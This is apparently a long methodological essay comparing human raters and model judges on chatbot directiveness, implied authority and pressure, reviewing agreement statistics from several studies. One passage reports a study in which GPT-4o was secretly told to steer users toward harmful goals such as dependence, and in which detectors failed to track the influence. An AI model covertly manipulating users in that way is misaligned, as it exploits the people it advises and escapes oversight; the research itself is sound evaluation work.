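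The problem is likely to be worst among the users who defer to the chatbot most, whom Anthropic's classifier for authority projection is meant to detect. Someone who thinks the chatbot knows better than she does may follow "You need to leave him this week" gratefully and report no pressure. Bodily measures wouldn't catch this. Sittenthaler and colleagues mention finding a stronger pulse response when people are restricted themselves than when they watch someone else being restricted, but on Brehm's theory people experience reactance only if they perceive a threat.

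One answer is that influence differs from pressure. The polite replies often gave reasons, such as that a lighter meal would be healthier, and a person who changes her mind for a good reason hasn't been pressured. If pressure means making it feel hard to decline, a message that never did so exerted none. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it leaves some of the most worrying messages to another scale, perhaps one for manipulation, where raters would have the same difficulty judging something designed to escape notice.

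Another response is to ask better questions. Asking "Did you feel pressured?" straight after the message relies on the user to recognise pressure and name it. She may find it easier to say what she thinks would have happened if she had refused, or whether she felt able to wait a month. A researcher could also tell her afterwards that the deadline in the reply had no basis, and ask whether she still thinks the decision was hers. Her answer would then be better informed, but only because an outsider had examined the text first.

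Chi and colleagues suggest using both kinds of evidence, with users reporting how a reply felt and trained raters or models recording what it contained. The user's report would not carry equal weight for all three qualities. A user who cheerfully obeys "Leave him tonight" has still received an order, so her report can't settle how directive the reply was. Her report counts for much more in judging pressure. If she denies feeling any, a rater who disagrees has to point to something in the reply that she could check for herself, such as an invented deadline.

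## How much agreement has been measured, quality by quality

Two raters who look for an invented deadline in a chatbot's reply should both find it, because it is stated in the text. Deciding whether the reply claims to know best, or steers the user towards someone else's interests, takes more guesswork. Researchers have measured this difference in agreement mostly by rating related qualities, such as calls to action, assertiveness and deference, with different texts, scales and raters each time. None of these studies had several people and several models rate directiveness, implied authority and pressure on the same replies. The relevance of each agreement figure therefore depends on how closely its scale matches one of those three qualities.

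### Telling people what to do

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) rated something close to directiveness in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, a study of how well chatbots change people's political views. In their second experiment, four models argued against the participant's position on a $15 federal minimum wage or in-state college tuition for undocumented students. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, scored 4,790 conversations on ten persuasion strategies, from 1 (absent) to 5 (pervasive and central).

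One of these strategies, call-to-action messaging, means urging the user to do something outside the chat. The rubric's example of a 5 begins "Call your state rep this week", and its example of a 3 is "You could consider learning more or talking to others." The scale therefore runs from soft to firm, like a directiveness scale, but specific advice also raises the score. A rater could defend a 3 or a 4 for "You might write to your representative on Tuesday", because it is both gentle and specific.

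The researchers compared one research assistant's ratings of 100 randomly chosen conversations with the model's ratings. They report a weighted kappa and a Pearson correlation for each strategy. The correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together and ignores any constant gap between them.

| Strategy | Weighted kappa, as published | Correlation, as published |
|---|---|---|
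| Calls to action | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Named sources and numbers | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Concrete alternatives and compromises | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Arguing against the user | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Messages tailored to the user | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Rapport and affirmation | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Appeals to morals and values | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Questions about the user | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Collaborative framing | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Hedging and tradeoffs | 0.22 | 0.11 |

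The published kappa and correlation columns may be swapped. All ten kappas are higher than the correlations for the same ratings, which is impossible if the kappas use squared penalties, a common choice for scales like this. The p-value given for hedging, 0.032, also fits the published kappa of 0.215 if that is really the correlation on 100 conversations. The published correlation of 0.114 would give a p-value of about 0.26. Swapping the columns would lower kappa to 0.91 for calls to action, 0.56 for moral appeals and 0.11 for hedging, but the strategies with the highest and lowest agreement would be the same.

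The assistant and the model agreed very closely about calls to action. But the assistant was the only human rater, so we don't know how closely two people would have agreed. Chen and colleagues also describe the assistant's job as checking whether the model's ratings were consistent with the conversation, and someone who has already seen a rating is likely to give a similar one.

Calls to action were also rare. The average score was about 1.2, so if a typical call to action scored 4, about seven of the 100 conversations contained one. The high kappa would then mean that the assistant and the model picked out the same few conversations, most of them probably obvious. It is weaker evidence that they would agree on how firm advice is when every reply contains some, as replies to "Should I leave him?" usually do.

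Agreement on hedging was low because the two raters read the rubric differently. The rubric asked them to score acknowledged uncertainty or real tradeoffs on a single scale. The assistant gave more weight to uncertain language, and the model gave more weight to tradeoffs. The researchers thought the assistant's reading was closer to the rubric's emphasis. For example, "A higher wage will help some workers and cost others their jobs" states a tradeoff but expresses no uncertainty, so the model might score it high and the assistant low.

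The two raters also split on collaborative framing, which means treating the conversation as joint problem-solving. The model marked chatbots down for moralising, while the assistant tended not to, generally because the chatbot wasn't openly hostile. Chen and colleagues call these reasonable differences in interpretation, which seems fair, but the results of a researcher who used only one rater would still depend on which one they chose.

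In the study, each extra point in the rating for calls to action went with a shift of 0.38 points towards the chatbot's side on a five-point attitude scale, and each extra point for hedging went with a shift of 0.12 points away from it. A person would largely reproduce the ratings behind the first result but not those behind the second. Even the first result may not show that calls to action persuade people, because the chatbot may make them after a participant already agrees. In one conversation, it told the participant to contact their representatives only after saying that the two of them were "on the same page".

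### Directness without human raters

*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) measured the directness of personal advice, a quality even closer to directiveness. Won and Hu gave eight models 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an online forum. They wanted to know whether a model that answers in, say, Korean gives the same advice as one told to answer in English as a native Korean speaker. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 (indirect) to 5 (direct), based on how explicitly the reply communicated its recommendations.

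No people rated directness, so the study can't show whether the judge rated it as people would. Won and Hu had a second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, rescore replies from three of the models to 100 of the questions. The two judges agreed on which way of prompting produced more direct advice overall, and on which produced more formality, emotional expressiveness, social attunement and concreteness.

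That is a much weaker test than kappa. If one judge gives the two sets of replies average scores of 3.0 and 3.2, and the other gives them 4.0 and 4.1, they agree on which set scores higher but could still disagree about most of the individual replies. When Won and Hu looked only at replies written by GPT-4o, the judges disagreed on just one of the 13 qualities, directness. GPT-4o found no difference between the two sets, and Claude found the persona's advice more direct.

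Translation is another difficulty, because the judge scored the Korean answers after a model had translated them into English. A phrase that sounds considerate in Korean may sound blunt in English, or the reverse. Won and Hu suggest that raters from the relevant linguistic and cultural backgrounds check the results.

### Sounding certain

Ratings of assertiveness measure something closer to implied authority than to directiveness, but they cover only how certain the speaker sounds, not whether the speaker claims a right to be believed or obeyed.

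Chen and colleagues had also planned to score confidence, on a scale that listed "should/must" as one sign of it. They dropped the scale because the ratings didn't differ between models or prompts. This was sensible for comparing persuasion strategies, but it removed the scale that would have been most informative about implied authority.

The standard human ratings come from Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*. They collected 800 texts from five sources, including newspaper comments, persuasive arguments, statements about scientific findings and arguments written by a language model. Fourteen coders rated the texts' assertiveness on a scale from 0 to 10. The correlation between each coder's scores and the average score ranged from 0.50 to 0.81, with a mean of about 0.70. If the average included the coder's own ratings, these figures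 are somewhat too high.

Ghafouri and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on the coders' ratings and tested it against a new group of people. They took GPT-4's explanations of why political statements were true or false and had GPT-4o write a less assertive and a more assertive version of each. In an online survey, 467 people in the United States each rated four explanations.

| Explanations compared | Rank correlation between model and people |
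|---|---|
| All | 0.59 |
| Less assertive versions only | 0.05 |
| Original versions only | 0.40 |
| More assertive versions only | 0.37 |

Much of the overall agreement came from differences that the researchers had created on purpose. The model could tell a timid explanation from a forceful one, but among the timid ones, its scores barely predicted which sounded more assertive to people. Agreement tends to fall when texts are this similar. Developers often need to compare such texts, though, because two versions of the same chatbot may both be mild and differ only slightly.

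More recent models do better on short texts. For *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) needed a judge to score how decisive each step of a model's reasoning sounded. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 300 short factual answers with inserted phrases such as "probably" and "almost certain", which people in an earlier survey had rated for strength. The judge's scores correlated with those ratings at 0.88.

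On longer texts the correlation was 0.63. These texts and their human ratings came from the 2024 collection, so the result doesn't add a new group of raters. The judge's typical error was about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The short test was easier partly because its human scores were assigned to each phrase rather than each answer. A judge with an accurate estimate of how strong people find "probably" could score "Joris Delle was probably born in Épinal, France" without using the rest of the sentence. Longer texts may mix hedged and unhedged sentences, and some sound assertive without the usual markers, such as "clearly" or "definitely". One such comment in the judge's prompt begins "Simpson lives in a fact-free world" and has a target score of 0.78.

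Gani and colleagues' scale also differs oddly from implied authority because they told the judge to give the maximum score to an answer that avoids the question. "Not enough information" therefore counts as fully decisive. This makes some sense for measuring whether a model hedges, but a study of authority would need the opposite rule, or at least a separate label, because a chatbot that says it can't tell whether the user should leave doesn't claim to know best.

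The number of texts scored at once also mattered. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper Google model, scoring 20 short answers together instead of one at a time raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.83, but scoring long texts together lowered it from 0.60 to 0.49. A single figure for how well models rate assertiveness would therefore be misleading, even for one model and one prompt.

### Deferring to the user

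The most detailed figures on standing come from a study of whether language models behave as they describe themselves, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026). Contreras sent 20 everyday requests to each of 25 models, five times each, and collected 2,500 replies. One request asked for restaurant recommendations, which gave the model a chance to express an opinion.

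After practicing on two replies with feedback, 151 people recruited online each rated six replies. Together they covered 300 replies, with about three people per reply. Three model judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the full collection, except for replies from their own company's models. People and judges rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with the same five statements, such as "The AI deferred to the user rather than offering its own judgment". Some raters saw a statement and others saw its reverse, so that a habit of agreeing with everything would cancel out.

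The table gives the intraclass correlations for individual replies.

| Quality | What raters judged | Among people (average of about three) | Among judges (single ratings) | Between judges and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | Held back from engaging with the request | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Verbosity | Gave more information than the user asked for | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Responsiveness | Addressed the user's own situation | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
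| Boldness | Took an original approach | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Deference | Deferred instead of offering a judgement | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

Deference is the most relevant of these, because a reply that defers leaves the decision with the user. Deferring is roughly the opposite of claiming deontic authority, the right to decide. On this scale, human raters hardly agreed with each other or with the model judges.

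We can learn very little about implied authority from the boldness figures, because the statement for rating replies mentioned only originality. "You must leave him" could reasonably score low on that scale, because it is forceful but conventional advice. In the questionnaire that the models answered about themselves, boldness also included confidence and a willingness to give opinions.

People did even worse relative to the judges than the table makes it look. The human column describes the average of about three ratings, and the judge column describes single ratings. The formula for averaged ratings also works in reverse. If k people rated each reply, then

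ICC(single) = ICC(average) / (k − (k − 1) · ICC(average))

With k = 3, a single person's reliability is about 0.08 for deference, 0.10 for boldness and 0.20 for guardedness. Chi and colleagues found the same figure as for deference when lay raters judged whether a chatbot was endorsing the user's view of other people, so one person's score on either quality is almost all noise.

The judges' figure for deference, 0.31, is higher but still poor. Contreras suggests that the judges may follow different conversational norms about what counts as deferring. The statement itself probably added to the disagreement, because it treats deferring and offering a judgement as alternatives, yet a text can do both, as in "It's your decision, but I'd leave him." Raters also have to score texts that arguably do neither, such as a plain list of three restaurants.

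Unreliable ratings also limit how closely two groups can agree, even if they have the same thing in mind. If R is the reliability of each group's average score, the highest correlation to expect is about

r(max) = √(R(people) · R(judges))

Averaging three judges would raise their reliability to about 0.57 for deference and 0.93 for guardedness, which puts the limits at about 0.34 and 0.63. The actual correlations between people and judges were 0.14 for deference and 0.60 for guardedness. Judges came close to the limit on guardedness but reached less than half of it on deference, which suggests that the judges and the people were rating partly different things.

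These limits are rough because the reliabilities come from different sets of replies. Agreement between judges and people on responsiveness was slightly above its calculated limit. Contreras also chose the 300 replies partly to cover low, middling and high scores from the judges. That widens the range of scores, which tends to raise agreement, so the 0.12 for deference may be too high.

### When averages work better than single scores

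Comparing chatbots doesn't require the right score for every reply, so Contreras also averaged the ratings for each of the 25 models and correlated the human raters' averages with the judges'.

| Quality | Correlation, judges scoring all 2,500 replies | Correlation, judges scoring only the 300 that people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Responsiveness | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.55 | 0.57 |
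| Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Deference | 0.25 | 0.38 |

Agreement on boldness improves the most. Judges were little help in finding original replies, but their average scores gave a fair idea of which models people would find more original. A developer could use the judges to compare two models, but not to collect original replies.

Agreement on deference stays low even though the human averages are based on a median of 37 ratings per model. Averaging reduces random errors but not a consistent difference in how people and judges understand the question. The human averages for deference also had a reliability of only 0.31, but low reliability can't be the whole explanation, because the human averages for verbosity were equally unreliable and still correlated with the judges' at 0.53.

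With only 25 models, these correlations are all imprecise. The 95% interval runs from 0.25 to 0.77 for boldness and from −0.21 to 0.59 for deference, so the two correlations might not really differ. The judges' usefulness is reasonably well established for boldness but has not been established for deference.

Asking the models about themselves would take even less work, but it works badly. All 25 models rejected deferential descriptions of themselves, with average scores between 1.0 and 2.0 out of 5. Across the five qualities, the average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was only 0.09.

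Contreras found that the models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated with the model judges' ratings at 0.53 but with people's ratings at only 0.18. He suggests that training may have given the models a shared idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. The evidence is thin, because the difference only just reached significance in a single test (p = 0.04). If he is right, several model judges could agree about a quality because of their similar training and still disagree with most people, and adding more model judges wouldn't reveal the problem.

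### Pressure and hidden motives

Pressure has the weakest evidence of the three qualities. Chen and colleagues' rubric includes a scale for moral appeals, such as "It's unjust to punish kids", which may pressure users by making them feel guilty about rejecting the argument. The assistant and the model often agreed on whether a chatbot relied on such appeals (kappa = 0.58). But an appeal to fairness needn't make anyone feel guilty, and neither rater judged whether it would. The rubric has no scale for urgency or threatened loss.

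There is more research on manipulation. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) define it in *The Hidden Puppet Master* as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's beliefs, desires or emotions. They had 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as money, health and relationships. In some conversations, the researchers had secretly told the model to steer the user towards a harmful goal, such as depending more on the chatbot, or a beneficial one. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

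Shen and colleagues then ran four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion on these conversations. The methods' scores didn't correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. Models that predicted the movement directly reached correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, although some consistently predicted too much change and others too little.

The detection methods may still have labelled the conversations correctly. An obvious guilt trip can fail, and Cox and colleagues' polite replies changed the most plans while feeling the least threatening. A detector could therefore correctly identify the tactics in a reply without giving a developer any information about how much the reply influenced its reader.

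Hidden motives are harder to agree on, because a rater may not have the information needed to judge them. One of the study's questions is "Should I start investing?" A chatbot with instructions to promote risky investments might answer, "Starting early matters more than starting perfectly," but a chatbot without those instructions might say the same. Raters who see only that reply have to guess at the motive, and two careful raters could guess differently. Unlike raters of ordinary chatbot replies, Shen and colleagues knew which instructions the model had received, and they had people check a sample of conversations to confirm that it had followed them.

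Raters can avoid the problem by judging only what the reply contains. They can see an invented deadline or a threat of loss without knowing the motive behind it, so agreement on pressure might be closer to agreement on calls to action than to agreement on manipulation. These studies don't test that, because none of them had people and models score urgency, guilt and threatened loss separately.

### Why some qualities are easier to rate

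Most of the qualities with high agreement involve something a rater can point to in the text, such as a call to action or a cited source. A rater who thinks a reply holds back can usually point to the part of the request it didn't answer. Deference is harder to judge because raters have to compare the reply with what it might have said and decide whether it left something out to let the user choose.

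Kappa was only 0.50 for questions about the user, even though question marks are easy to spot. Raters were instructed in the rubric to leave out rhetorical questions and count those meant to understand the user's situation, so they had to judge what each question was for. "Doesn't that seem unfair?", for example, might be a real question or just an argument.

Authority isn't always hard to rate either. Alnasser and colleagues' judge did well on it, probably because the models openly referred users to professionals. The low figures come from cases where the reader has to infer the chatbot's standing from how it writes.

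Differences in training can't fully explain the pattern. The research assistant who rated calls to action presumably knew the rubric better than Contreras's volunteers, who practiced on only two replies. But those volunteers rated the same replies for both guardedness and deference after the same practice, and they agreed much more about guardedness than about deference.

Poor wording of the scales may explain more of the disagreement. The deference and hedging scales each combine two things that can occur separately, and agreement was low on both. A rater with separate scales for "leaves the decision to the user" and "gives an opinion" could score "It's your decision, but I'd leave him" high on both. If agreement on those two scales were still low, the difficulty would lie in judging standing itself.

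## What human standard a model judge should be held to

People disagree so much about deference that no judge can agree closely with all of them. A model judge can still appear to do better than people, because researchers often compare the judge with a panel's average but compare people with each other, and the average is easier to match.

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, compared human raters with a model judge on business advice. Sixteen practising managers rated a model's recommendations for ten business decisions, scoring each from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including how far they agreed with it and how easily someone could act on it. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the same recommendations.

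On average, two managers' scores correlated at only 0.158, while the judge's scores correlated at 0.715 with the managers' mean. The researchers correctly conclude that the judge matches the managers as a group more consistently than one manager matches another. This doesn't show that the judge is better than a manager, because no manager's scores were compared with the mean.

We can estimate how well one manager would match the mean of the other 15. Suppose that all the managers respond to the same underlying quality, with independent errors of equal size. If r is the correlation between two managers, one manager's correlation with the mean of m others should be

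r(one, mean of m) = r / √(r + (1 − r)/m)

With r = 0.158 and m = 15, this gives about 0.34, so the judge's lead shrinks from 0.56 to 0.37, which is still large. The same reasoning in reverse suggests that the judge would correlate with a single manager at about 0.33, roughly twice as well as another manager would.

The assumption of equal errors is doubtful, because one pair of managers correlated at 0.88 and another at −0.24. Some managers may therefore have matched the others much better than 0.34. The managers also gave very high scores, averaging 4.58 out of 5, which left little room for their rankings to agree.

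The study also covers only ten recommendations. Each has four scores, which gives 40 points of comparison, but scores for the same recommendation tend to rise and fall together. If the 40 points carry no more information than ten independent ones, the 95% interval for the judge's correlation runs from about 0.15 to 0.93. The judge may well have outperformed a typical manager, but ten recommendations are too few to establish that.

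### Holding out one rater at a time

When every rater's scores are available, researchers don't need to assume equal errors. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compares each rater's scores with the median of the other raters' scores. Pooling these comparisons gives the held-out rater baseline, which measures how well a person does at roughly the judge's task.

He and colleagues applied it to three existing sets of ratings from software engineering. In one, three people rated each of 1,163 short summaries of code. In another, six people rated 400 commit messages, the notes programmers write to explain a change to their code. In the third, nine students rated how readable 124 pieces of code were. Some of the qualities rated, such as whether a summary is concise, seem about as subjective as directiveness.

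For each collection, He and colleagues used the judge that had performed best in the original study: GPT-4-turbo for the summaries, GPT-4 for the commit messages and Mistral Large for readability. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

| Quality | People with each other | Judge with the panel's median | Held-out person with the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary content, Java | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
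| Summary conciseness, Java | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Summary fluency, Java | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Summary content, Python | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Summary conciseness, Python | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Summary fluency, Python | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Commit message: what changed | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Commit message: why it changed | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

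On the last two qualities, the judge looks better than people by the usual comparison but worse by the held-out one, even though both use the same ratings. The judges fell below the held-out baseline on all nine qualities, though the gap for why a change was made was only 0.03, and the gap for readability could be due to chance.

The baseline works poorly with small panels. With only three raters, the held-out person is compared with the median of two scores, which is nearly as noisy as one score. That is why the first and last columns are so close for the summaries. He and colleagues therefore also treated the judge as an extra rater, measured its agreement with each person separately, and averaged the results. People agreed with each other more than the judge agreed with them on all nine qualities, and only the difference for readability could plausibly be zero.

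Newer models didn't consistently do better. He and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 with the original studies' prompts, and each model beat the original judge on at most four of the nine qualities. The newer models might have done better with prompts written for them.

But judges sometimes match or outperform people. CodeVisionary, a system in which several copies of a model score a text and then negotiate, reached 0.52 on readability, against 0.40 for a held-out person, and roughly matched people on conciseness. On fluency, it scored far below people, with 0.02 for Java and 0.09 for Python. A developer who found that a judge matched people on directiveness would therefore still have to check it on implied authority and pressure.

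### Why disputed texts flatter the judge

On texts that people disagree about, a model judge will usually appear to beat people, even if it is no better than they are. Suppose two raters score the pressure in a reply as 2 and 4. They are two points apart, but a third rater, whether a person or a model, who gives it a 2, a 3 or a 4 is only one point away from them on average. The third rater looks more reliable than either of the first two because the researcher chose a reply on which those two disagreed.

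On the summaries where all three people gave different scores for content, agreement among people was close to zero, which was guaranteed by selecting only those summaries. GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, 0.43 above the held-out baseline in both languages.

He and colleagues then put a person in the judge's place. They held out each rater position in turn, selected the summaries on which the other two raters disagreed, and scored the held-out rater against those two. On average, the human judge led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. Because every position took a turn as judge, the human lead can't mean that the person judging was better than the others. It comes from selecting summaries on which the other two disagreed, so GPT-4-turbo's lead isn't evidence of superior judgement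 either.

The commit messages allowed a cleaner test because each had six raters. On the half that people disputed most, GPT-4's agreement with the median about why a change was made was 0.63, and a held-out person's was 0.57. Agreement among people was 0.40. When He and colleagues used three raters to pick the disputed messages and the other three to assess them, GPT-4's lead fell to 0.03, though it still led by 0.07 when they compared it with individual raters. GPT-4 was probably about as good as a person on these messages, although the original gap of more than 0.2 suggests it was much better.

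For researchers who want a single score, He and colleagues propose human-ceiling agreement, or HCA. It gives less weight to disputed texts:

HCA = Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Jᵢ) / Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Hᵢ)

For text i, Hᵢ is the average distance between two people's scores, and Jᵢ is the average distance between the judge's score and each person's. Rᵢ is the average distance between people's scores and those of a random scorer who uses each number as often as people do. The weight wᵢ is Rᵢ − Hᵢ, or zero if that is negative. A score of 0 means the judge is no better than random, and 1 means it is as close to people as they are to each other.

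Suppose all five scores on a scale are equally common. Three people score one reply 5, 5 and 5, and another 4, 4 and 3. The judge gives both replies a 4. The first reply gets a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 0.67, and HCA comes to 0.60. A reply that people scored 1, 3 and 5 would get no weight, because those scores are further apart than random scores would be.

Ignoring that reply makes sense if the disagreement is noise. But if the disagreement reflects real differences between readers, as it may for pressure, HCA discards the replies a developer most needs to see.

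The measure did expose some bad failures. On the conciseness of Java summaries, the three newer models scored between −0.32 and −0.42, which is worse than random. The measure was much less informative about readability. Most judges scored close to 1, but the students' scores were only slightly closer to each other than random scores would have been, so a judge needed little skill to match them.

### Could the model replace one of the raters?

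A panel of hundreds of people makes the median or majority very stable, but it doesn't make its members agree. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) had 288 people compare arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each person judged ten of 50 pairs, choosing the more persuasive argument in each. About 58 people judged each pair, and GPT-5-mini judged all 50.

Krippendorff's alpha among the human raters was only 0.118. Two raters chose the same argument 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority of raters 72% of the time, an apparent lead of 16 percentage points.

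Here too, the judge was compared with the majority, which is easier to agree with than the individuals people were compared with. This difference accounts for most of the model's apparent lead. The average person agreed with the majority on 65.2% of the pairs, which cuts the lead to about seven points, or three to four pairs out of 50. With so few pairs, that could easily be luck. The published figures also imply that the model agreed with a randomly chosen person about 57% to 59% of the time, very close to the 56% for two people.

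Calderon and colleagues proposed a different standard in 2025, the alternative annotator test, which checks whether a model could replace one human rater. As Bamberger and colleagues describe it, the test removes each rater from the panel in turn and scores both that rater and the model by the share of the remaining raters who gave the same answer.

The test's main result, the winning rate, comes from a separate statistical test of the model against each person. Bamberger and colleagues couldn't use the winning rate because ten pairs per person were too few for those tests, so they reported the advantage probability, which is how often the model does at least as well as the person it replaces. GPT-5-mini's advantage probability was 84.1%.

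GPT-5-mini's 84.1% is less decisive than it sounds, because ties count in the model's favour and are common when there are only two possible answers. The model loses only when it picks the minority answer and the person it replaces picks the majority one. A coin flip would pick the minority answer half the time, so it would lose in about half of the 65.2% of cases where the person sides with the majority, and score about 67%. A second person would lose in half of the cases where two people disagree, or about 22%, and score about 78%. GPT-5-mini therefore scored about six points higher than an ordinary person would, and different choices on five of the 50 pairs could have erased that lead.

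The test suits a researcher deciding whether to pay for another human rater or use a model. However, it sets the standard at whatever level people reach. When one person's score is nearly all noise, as Contreras found for deference, a model could be as good as a person and still give a researcher almost no information about an individual reply.

### When almost every text gets the same label

Even a fair comparison with people can mislead if nearly all the texts have the quality in question. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied 452 spoken conversations in which people in the United Kingdom discussed feminism with GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the transcripts and recorded whether the chatbot used each of six techniques, including hedging. It also recorded whether the chatbot was sycophantic and whether it engaged with the user's reasons.

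Two members of the research team coded the same 19 transcripts to check the judge. These are the second coder's results for hedging:

| | Judge: hedging | Judge: no hedging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder: hedging** | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| **Coder: no hedging** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | 14 | 5 | 19 |

The coder and the judge agreed on 15 of the 19 transcripts, or 0.79. Because both usually found hedging, chance agreement was also high:

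(18/19 × 14/19) + (1/19 × 5/19) = 0.71

Kappa is therefore (0.79 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.27 when calculated from the unrounded figures. That value depends entirely on the one transcript in which both found no hedging. If the coder had found hedging there too, agreement would have fallen only from 15 transcripts to 14, but kappa would have fallen to zero.

The first coder found hedging in 14 of the same transcripts and agreed with the judge on 17, only two more than the second coder did, but kappa was 0.73. A reader who saw only one of these kappas would form a very different opinion of the judge depending on which one it was.

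The two human coders didn't agree especially well about hedging either. Frantzi and colleagues don't report how often the coders matched, but the counts imply either 13 or 15 of the 19. The judge therefore agreed with each coder at least as often as the coders agreed with each other, so its low kappa with the second coder is only weak evidence that it was worse than a person at recognising hedging.

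To deal with lopsided labels, Frantzi and colleagues also report a prevalence-adjusted version of kappa. For two labels, it fixes chance agreement at 0.50, however often the raters use each label:

PABAK = (Ao − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 2Ao − 1

The PABAK between the judge and the second coder on hedging is 0.58. PABAK stands for "prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa", but its formula only rescales percent agreement, so it brings back the problem that kappa was meant to solve. A judge that marked hedging as present in every transcript, without reading any, would have agreed with the second coder on 18 of 19. Its PABAK would be 0.89, much higher than the real judge's, but its kappa would be zero.

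The same objection applies to the judge's average agreement across all eight codes, which was 92.1% with the first coder and 90.1% with the second. Most of the codes were nearly always present, and one technique, pivoting away from the user's argument, was usually absent. A fixed answer sheet that marked everything present except pivoting would have agreed with the first coder 90.8% of the time and with the second 95.4% of the time, the latter more often than the judge did. These averages therefore can't show that the judge read the transcripts with any care.

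Calculating agreement separately for each label is more informative. For "hedging", this is twice the number of transcripts in which both the judge and the second coder found hedging, divided by the judge's count plus the coder's count, which gives 28/32, or 0.88. The same calculation for "no hedging" gives 2/6, or 0.33. These figures suggest that the two agreed about when the chatbot hedged but not about when it didn't. However, both found no hedging in only one transcript, which is far too few to settle the second point, whichever formula is used.

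A yes-or-no label for directiveness would have the same weakness. Nearly every reply to "Should I leave him?" contains some advice, so a judge that always answered "directive" would have high percent agreement with human raters.

### Within one level of the human rating

Scales with several levels can hide the same weakness. Sharma and colleagues checked how often their judge came within one severity level of the human rating. A judge that always answered "mild" would fail this test only on severe conversations. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a random sample, the always-"mild" judge would therefore pass more than 99.9% of the time, compared with the "over 95%" reported for the real judge. It would pass less often if the sample contained extra severe cases.

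The test ignores errors between neighbouring levels, but these can matter a lot. Suppose people would rate five conversations in 10,000 as severe and 50 as moderate. A judge that rated all 55 as severe would report eleven times as many severe conversations as people would, without being off by more than one level on any of them. The 95% figure rules out frequent large errors, so it gives some support to broad comparisons, such as the finding that these problems were more common in conversations about relationships than in technical ones. It gives little support to any exact rate of severe cases.

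The managerial study shows how a judge can do poorly on this measure and well on another. Claude's scores were within one point of the managers' mean only 57.5% of the time, because it scored the recommendations about a point lower than they did on average. A judge that gave every recommendation a 4 would probably have done much better, since it would be within one point whenever the managers averaged 3 or more. But that judge couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones, which Claude did fairly well.

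Whether a constant gap matters depends on what the scores are for. If a judge rates the pressure in every reply one point lower than people do, a developer can still use it to compare this year's chatbot with last year's, because the gap cancels out. But if the developer plans to rewrite every reply that scores 4 or more, the judge will miss the replies that people would score at least 4 but less than 5.

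## Whether people and models respond to the same features

A model judge's average score doesn't show whether it reacts to the same words as people do. A judge that scores every reply one point low may still react to the same words. In Contreras's study, model judges' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with reply length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Such a judge will match people as long as the long replies are also the padded ones, but not when a long reply needed the space.

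Something similar could happen with directiveness for at least three reasons. A model judge may rank replies as people do but use a different threshold for calling one directive. It may rate advice as less pushy when the advice matches what it would recommend. Or several judges may make the same mistake because their developers trained them in similar ways, so their agreement seems to confirm a wrong rating.

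### Where each rater draws the line

Some examiners mark every essay harder than their colleagues do. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, estimates how much harder:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here pₖ is the chance that a rater gives a text the score k on some question, and pₖ₋₁ is the chance of the score just below. θ is how much of the quality the text has. δ is how much of that quality the question requires; for example, "Is this an order?" requires more than "Does this suggest anything?" τₖ is how hard it is to reach k from the score below. α is the rater's severity, or reluctance to give the higher score.

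Suppose one rater is equally likely to give a reply a 3 or a 4. For a rater whose severity is lower by 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the 4, so when choosing between those two scores, they pick the 4 about 73% of the time. Because α is the same for every text, raters who differ only in severity will rank texts the same way, apart from chance.

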